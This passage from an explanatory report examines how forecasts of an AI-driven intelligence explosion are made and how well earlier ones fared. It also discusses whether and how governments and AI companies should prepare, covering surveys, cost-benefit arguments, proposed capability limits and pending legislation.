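The November forecasts mostly come from people who write publicly about AI timelines, and several of them were reacting to the same METR report. The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

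### What AI researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described roughly the same path as the AI Futures model, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then learns to do research.

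They disagreed about what would happen after that, and when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Company researchers see more of the latest systems, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected AI to advance quickly.

The sample can't show how common these views are. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. The researchers found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations and professional contacts, so people who had never taken the idea seriously were less likely to be included. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured.

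Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. A company might keep a model internal to avoid helping its competitors and to use the compute for its own research instead of serving customers. Others pointed out that companies need revenue and have to impress investors. If the first group is right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist for some time before outsiders knew which forecasts were correct.

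## How wording changes a forecast, and how earlier forecasts fared

Two forecasters can agree about how fast AI is improving and still give dates decades apart because they are answering different questions. The wording of a question, the choice of statistic and an unstated condition can each change the forecast date by years.

### Tasks or occupations

The research group AI Impacts found the largest known effect of wording when it surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second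 date should be no later than the first.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents had to think about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they answered the occupations question. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when full automation would be feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap in the first round of the survey too. Respondents then put full automation of occupations 122 years away, but gave a date of around 2061 for tasks.

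The answers also depended on the form of the question. Half the respondents chose a year for a given probability, and the other half chose a probability for a given year. For the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents chose the year and 34 years away when they chose the probability.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, choosing a year | 2040 |
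| All tasks, choosing a probability | 2057 |
| All tasks, both methods combined | 2047 |
| All occupations, both methods combined | 2116 |

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073, partly because he also averaged the answers differently. He recommends reporting two points instead of one: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even these don't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

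The survey also asked about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. When asked instead how likely explosive progress was after machines could do every task, the median respondent gave a 20% chance within two years and 80% within 30 years.

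The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050. This milestone is narrower than the earlier ones because it leaves out physical work, so the date isn't directly comparable with either of the earlier dates. The survey also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic and most of the year's mathematical results.

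### The most likely year and the median

None of *AI 2027*'s authors was confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast had slipped to 2028 by publication. Lifland's median was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

A forecaster can consistently call 2027 the most likely year and still expect AGI to come later. Here is an invented example:

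| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 18% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| 2031–2040 | 24% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030. The probability that it will not have arrived by the end of 2027 is 76%. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because the technology can arrive only a little earlier than expected but can arrive much later.

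Confusing the two figures can make it look as if a forecaster has changed their mind. Someone with the probabilities in the table could say "most likely 2027" one month and "median 2030" the next without changing their forecast. AI Futures Project says that in early 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but by less than the comparison implied. Some of the articles also attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though the website used Lifland's inputs at the time.

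### What a forecast assumes

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and this assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. Readers who see only the 60% in a headline, without the condition, would wrongly conclude that the forecaster thinks the milestone is more likely than not. Mowshowitz notes that his own dates would also be later if companies or governments agreed to limit the pace.

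The 2050 date from the 2026 survey is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. A 62.5% chance under that condition is therefore a 50% chance overall. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057. The question was about when most of the survey's panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival.

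### Scenarios and headlines

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that his group wrote its scenario because there were few good ones that played events all the way through. Playing events through makes a forecast easier to understand and check, but every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the full sequence has about a 35% chance.

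Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more likely, but people tend to judge that it does. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, even though its scenario required both the break and an invasion. A vivid account of how AI might take over research could have the same effect on readers, even if its writers state their uncertainty clearly.

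Headlines leave out even more. A typical one, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, doesn't mention that the same survey also produced the date 2116. Academics are selective too. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one.

### Predictions from the twentieth century

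Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. He and Newell had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His forecast allowed for being wrong, so one miss doesn't refute it, but Simon's was much too early.

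Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, was more careful. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range has four years left, and several forecasts from November 2026 fall inside it.

The most precise prediction came from the 1960 population model that Thorstad compares with Bostrom's. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures, and it became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, as Li and colleagues recount. That date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. A simplified version of the curve that starts from 3 billion people in 1960 gives about 5.5 billion for 1990, close to the real 5.3 billion, but about 30 billion for 2020, when the real figure was under 8 billion. A hyperbolic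 curve can therefore fit new data for decades before it goes badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust the later part of any similar curve for AI.

### Always twenty years away?

Individual examples may be misleading because people remember the boldest failures. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They suspected that such dates reflect forecasters' preferences more than the state of AI, since twenty years is near enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to check soon. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', but Katja Grace later traced that result to a spreadsheet error.

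Both large surveys fit the pattern. In the 2023 survey, the date for all tasks was 24 years ahead, as was the date for AGI in the 2026 survey. The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Patel don't fit it, because they are mostly for the next few years. The short timescale makes them easier to test, but not more likely to be right.

This kind of record is also biased, because until human-level AI exists, only predictions that were too early can be proved wrong. Someone who said in 1970 that it would take 200 years may be badly wrong, but nobody can show it yet. A fairer test has to use milestones that AI has already reached or forecasts for a fixed date.

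On that test, some recent forecasts were much too late. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years. Li and colleagues note that AI solved one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, three years after the survey. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before that survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

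Kokotajlo's record is similarly mixed. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the following five years that Astral Codex Ten considers largely correct. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

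Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
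| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores were mostly accurate. Some are less impressive than they look, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time the survey opened. Forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure was already out of date, and they expected far more public concern than there was.

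These forecasters mostly followed AI closely already, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, yet the group still underestimated revenue. Those who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate overall than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy in predicting next year's test scores is therefore little guide to who is right about AGI.

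In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on pace.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace shown in the group's published chart, but that chart contained an error. They were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the chart.

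The overall grade also depends on how one combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. They graded themselves, but they published the data and chose a method that made them look worse, so self-interest probably did not inflate the grade.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The 65% figure may already be out of date. In February, AI's speed-up of research was one of the measures behind schedule, but by November METR's estimate for Anthropic put it five months ahead.

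### Do forecasters have reasons to be wrong?

The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspects that some of the grandest claims about AI are made with "at least one eye on marketing". Writers who warn about AI may get more attention for predicting an early date. Academics may worry more about sounding like science fiction, which would push them towards later dates.

People also choose their field partly because of what they expect. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences, and those at the one on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) raises the same concern about an older survey, in which 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI.

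AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by writing to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague, but only 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so their underrepresentation probably makes the published dates a little too late.

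Correcting for bias can also go wrong. In 2021 Lifland's median for AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were inclined towards early dates. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two AI tests, and by the end of 2024 his median was 2032. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022. Forecasters' incentives are a reason to check their evidence more carefully, but we can't tell from incentives which way to adjust a date, or by how much.

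Forecasts of human-level AI from the 1960s were far too early, while several from the past few years predicted particular abilities too late. This record supports a wide range of dates better than it supports moving every current forecast in the same direction. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues for a wide range because well-informed people have long disagreed, and giving a narrow one means assuming that those who disagree almost never have the better judgment. Median forecasts can move by decades within a few years, so a forecast that rules out either 2028 or 2045 needs unusually strong evidence.

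### What to ask of a forecast

- What exactly has to happen, and does it count when the technology is possible or only when people use it?
- Is the date a median, a most likely year or the setting of a story?
- What chance does the forecaster give to a date ten years later, or to never?
- What does the forecast assume about slowdowns, and how likely is that assumption to hold?
- Which inputs come from data, and which are guesses?
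- When did the forecaster make it, and what has happened since?
- What should happen within the next year if it is right, and how did the forecaster's previous short-term predictions turn out?

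## Whether to prepare before the evidence is settled

A rapid speed-up could begin before forecasters agree on whether to expect one. The sixth step of the argument is that society should start preparing without waiting for them to agree. Whether that is right depends on how much better early preparation would work than late preparation, and whether the difference is worth the resources.

### Why later could be too late

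Making policy usually takes years. If a year's worth of AI progress took five weeks, a law that needed two years to pass would arrive after about 21 years' worth of progress. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the problem by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that even a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision. People would not think any faster during an intelligence explosion, so living through such a decade would be like living through an ordinary century while awake for only 100 minutes a day.

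MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI could solve some of the problems it creates, but others would arrive before the AI that could solve them. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, spending more on today's methods helps only until it does. But a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and any superintelligence built there later would belong to that group.

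Other solutions depend on human schedules. Treaties take time to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and officials need time to learn a new subject. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will become most powerful. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, and its rivals might make the same choice. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but the deal also has to hold once the winner is strong enough to break it.

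### A simple calculation

A modest chance of great harm can justify spending money now. To use invented figures, suppose preparation costs $10 billion, a speed-up would do $1 trillion of damage to an unprepared society, and preparation would prevent a tenth of that damage, or $100 billion.

| Chance of a speed-up | Expected damage prevented | Result after paying $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 billion | Gain of $40 billion |
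| 20% | $20 billion | Gain of $10 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | Break-even |
| 5% | $5 billion | Loss of $5 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | Loss of $9 billion |

The first measure is worth taking if the probability of a speed-up is above 10%, which is the measure's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. A more expensive measure needs a higher probability. Pausing AI development, for example, would break even at 60% if it cost $300 billion in delayed medicines and other benefits and prevented half the damage. Someone who puts the chance of a speed-up at 20% should therefore support the first measure and oppose the pause.

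The table leaves out the option of waiting. A government could watch for a speed-up and spend the $10 billion only if one began. At a 20% chance of a speed-up, the expected spending would be $2 billion, and waiting would be the better choice if late preparation prevented more than 60% as much damage as early preparation. At a 50% chance, late preparation would have to prevent more than 90% as much. Waiting also assumes that the government would recognise a speed-up when it began, and outsiders might not.

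Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They argue that nobody has a precise model of AI risk or similar past events to learn from, so the probabilities are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and a restriction meant to reduce the danger could increase it. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

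The first objection is less serious for cheap measures. If a measure is worth its cost once the chance of a speed-up reaches 1%, people who put that chance at 5% and 50% can both support it. The objection that a policy might backfire is harder to answer, because no probability of a speed-up would justify a measure that made the outcome worse. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the broader conclusion that society can give "speculative" risks low priority and wait until they are more immediate to prepare.

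### Which work gains from an early start

The calculation treats preparation as one thing, but some kinds of work lose value when people do them too early. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared them. (An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.)

Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe might find that another kind matters more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought research this specific might be less than a tenth as valuable if done early as it would be later.

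Work that builds general capacity benefits from an early start. An hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work, and money, skills and political influence remain useful even if the problem turns out to be different. It is also better to correct a mistaken strategy before more effort goes into it. Ord thought early work of this kind could be worth ten times as much as later work. He was less sure about research that has to happen in stages, like the floors of a skyscraper. Such research needs a head start, but the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

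When Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, so he assumed that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The same reasoning leads to different advice for someone who expects automated AI research in 2027. A campaign to recruit students would take effect too late, and the systems to study already exist, so it makes more sense to work on them directly. Someone whose median date is 2050 still has good reason to build general capacity.

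Some direct work is useful even if the wait is long. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that people who attempt concrete research learn things they would never learn from planning. For example, a government that tries a reporting rule on a few companies will soon discover which figures they can supply.

### What early rules can get wrong

Laws, like research, can be shortsighted. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can lock in categories too soon. For example, a law might label all AI used in hiring "high-risk", even though that would include both software that rejects applicants and software that only turns scanned forms into text.

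In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give examples from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, but later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

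Early rules can also protect the companies already ahead. Requiring a licence to build powerful AI would probably leave fewer competitors. More products would then depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would have less of the access they need to study safety. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to be able to slow AI research, acknowledge that such a power, if badly designed, could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. They also count delayed benefits, such as medical cures, as a drawback of slowing research.

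Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures, but want stronger reasons for them. They also doubt that limits on who can build powerful AI would last. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the main methods for building AI are widely known. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but restricting them becomes less effective as training gets cheaper.

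These objections are strong against broad restrictions that take effect immediately, but much weaker against collecting information or writing an emergency plan. Waiting also doesn't reliably produce better rules, because a government that starts only after an emergency has begun will have to write them in a hurry.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to suffer a shock and keep working. Most of the measures they recommend would be worth having whether AI progress is fast or slow:

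- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- paying for research on AI risks and hiring more technical experts into government
- setting up early-warning systems, requiring reports of harmful incidents and protecting whistleblowers
- helping defenders use AI, for instance to find security flaws before attackers do.

In a later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that schools, hospitals and power grids often can't afford good security testing, so governments could help them get it. They also suggest that companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. Both measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

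One group of their recommendations does depend on the future being fairly normal. They favour competition, open models that anyone can download, and several regulators instead of one, but say these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing the measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

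Resilience also has limits if progress becomes very fast. AI might speed up attack and defence equally in computer security, but Chan and colleagues point out that a biological virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Better defences at hospitals also would not stop an AI company from losing control of its own systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping advanced AI from dangerous users delays their access by at most a few months, because open models are only that far behind. During an intelligence explosion, however, four months could bring as much progress as about three and a half years at today's rate. The same delay could then be far more useful, though also harder to maintain.

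They think governments have neglected resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies. A president can restrict a few companies more easily. "No regret" policies can therefore be hard to carry out even when almost everyone agrees with them.

### Measures that both camps accept

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the authors of *AI 2027*. The two groups disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a decade, but Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists several policies that all five support:

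- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their systems during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should hire people who can follow and evaluate developments in AI.
- Present-day AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
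- Researchers should develop ways to control AI that still work if its goals turn out to be wrong.

They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything like it, would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this without expecting an explosion, because information about new abilities and safety incidents is useful even if none happens.

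In 2025, all five also thought that AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team now expects much faster progress, but this does not undermine the shared policies, which the five chose because they made sense on either view.

Other groups have looked for measures with the same property. daily.dev's *Import AI 456* describes "Radical Optionality", a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI that governments build the ability to audit and regulate AI now, but use it only as much as necessary. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but much less clarity about how much AI progress will speed up or how dangerous that would be. It still recommends some preparation. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, IFP adds that the right preparation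 might let AI improve faster and spread more widely than it does today, because society could manage the risks.

### Visibility, steering and adaptation

Chan and colleagues set out a more ambitious programme. Its first priority is visibility, because companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them. Existing reporting rules, such as those in California, New York and the European Union, either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify which figures to report.

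Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard measures to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover how much research is done by AI, how fast algorithms are improving, who approves wider internal use of a new system, and any incidents. Governments could also require an independent evaluation before a company uses a system internally, or place inspectors inside the company, as the United States does at nuclear power plants.

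With such figures, people could agree in advance on when an intelligence explosion has started. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, no single one will convince people that something serious is happening. They suggest a fixed trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Such a measure can move quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But this is the company's own measure, and a trigger would need a definition that companies could not easily adjust.

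The second priority is steering, or influencing how fast AI research becomes automated and which problems it addresses. Governments could allow further development only if monitoring is adequate, or limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. They could arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs in an emergency, and require some tests to run on computers with no outside connection. Prizes, tax incentives and shares of computing power could direct more research towards safety or neglected diseases.

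Competition between countries makes AI development harder to steer, since no country wants to slow down while others continue. Chan and colleagues therefore want research on how to verify an agreement, early sharing of incident reports, and war games for officials. Much of this is cheap and reversible, whereas a cap on capabilities is neither and so needs a higher probability of harm to justify it.

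Chan and colleagues' third priority is adapting to the effects of an intelligence explosion on the rest of society. Governments could write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises or loss of control over AI, and learn to use AI safely in their own work. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials in sensitive jobs often can't use the best models available to the public, and that changing procurement rules takes time. Chan and colleagues would also fund medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, give citizens and civil society the means to detect abuses, and ensure that governments' AI systems follow the law. Most of these measures would be useful after a slow transition too.

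### Company thresholds and proposed limits

AI companies have also made several commitments and proposals. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk teams have. All this is voluntary, and METR's redacted assessment shows how much a company can still withhold.

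Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the acceleration has happened or if the company expects it. Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had seen from current models. Including expectations in the threshold allows a company to act before the evidence is complete. But the threshold is company policy, not law, and Anthropic decides when it has been met.

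Companies are reluctant to slow down alone because a competitor might overtake them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

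Lifland and colleagues go further. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so they call for a pause or substantial slowdown now, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Mowshowitz offers a useful test for such plans, which is whether they could be carried out in time if the crucial events come in 2027 and would still work if they come later.

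On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents as a starting point for shared standards. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, and he has a point if companies can keep moving them.

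The proposal's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures the same thing as pretraining loss. A week earlier, Pachocki had called for industry-wide limits based on it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He offered to collaborate on shared measures and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit, spend the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning, and end up with a much more capable model that still complied. A workable limit would therefore need several measures and someone outside the companies to check them.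 The proposal has so far led to no agreement and has no legal force.

### Laws and diplomacy

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

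In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". Britain does not yet have a dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

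| Proposal | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some unintended actions by models, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft; not law |
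| Manchester Compact | Principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Planned; not yet agreed |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Chan and colleagues recommend, since it includes both inspectors and a way to limit the pace. But most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, which would be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.
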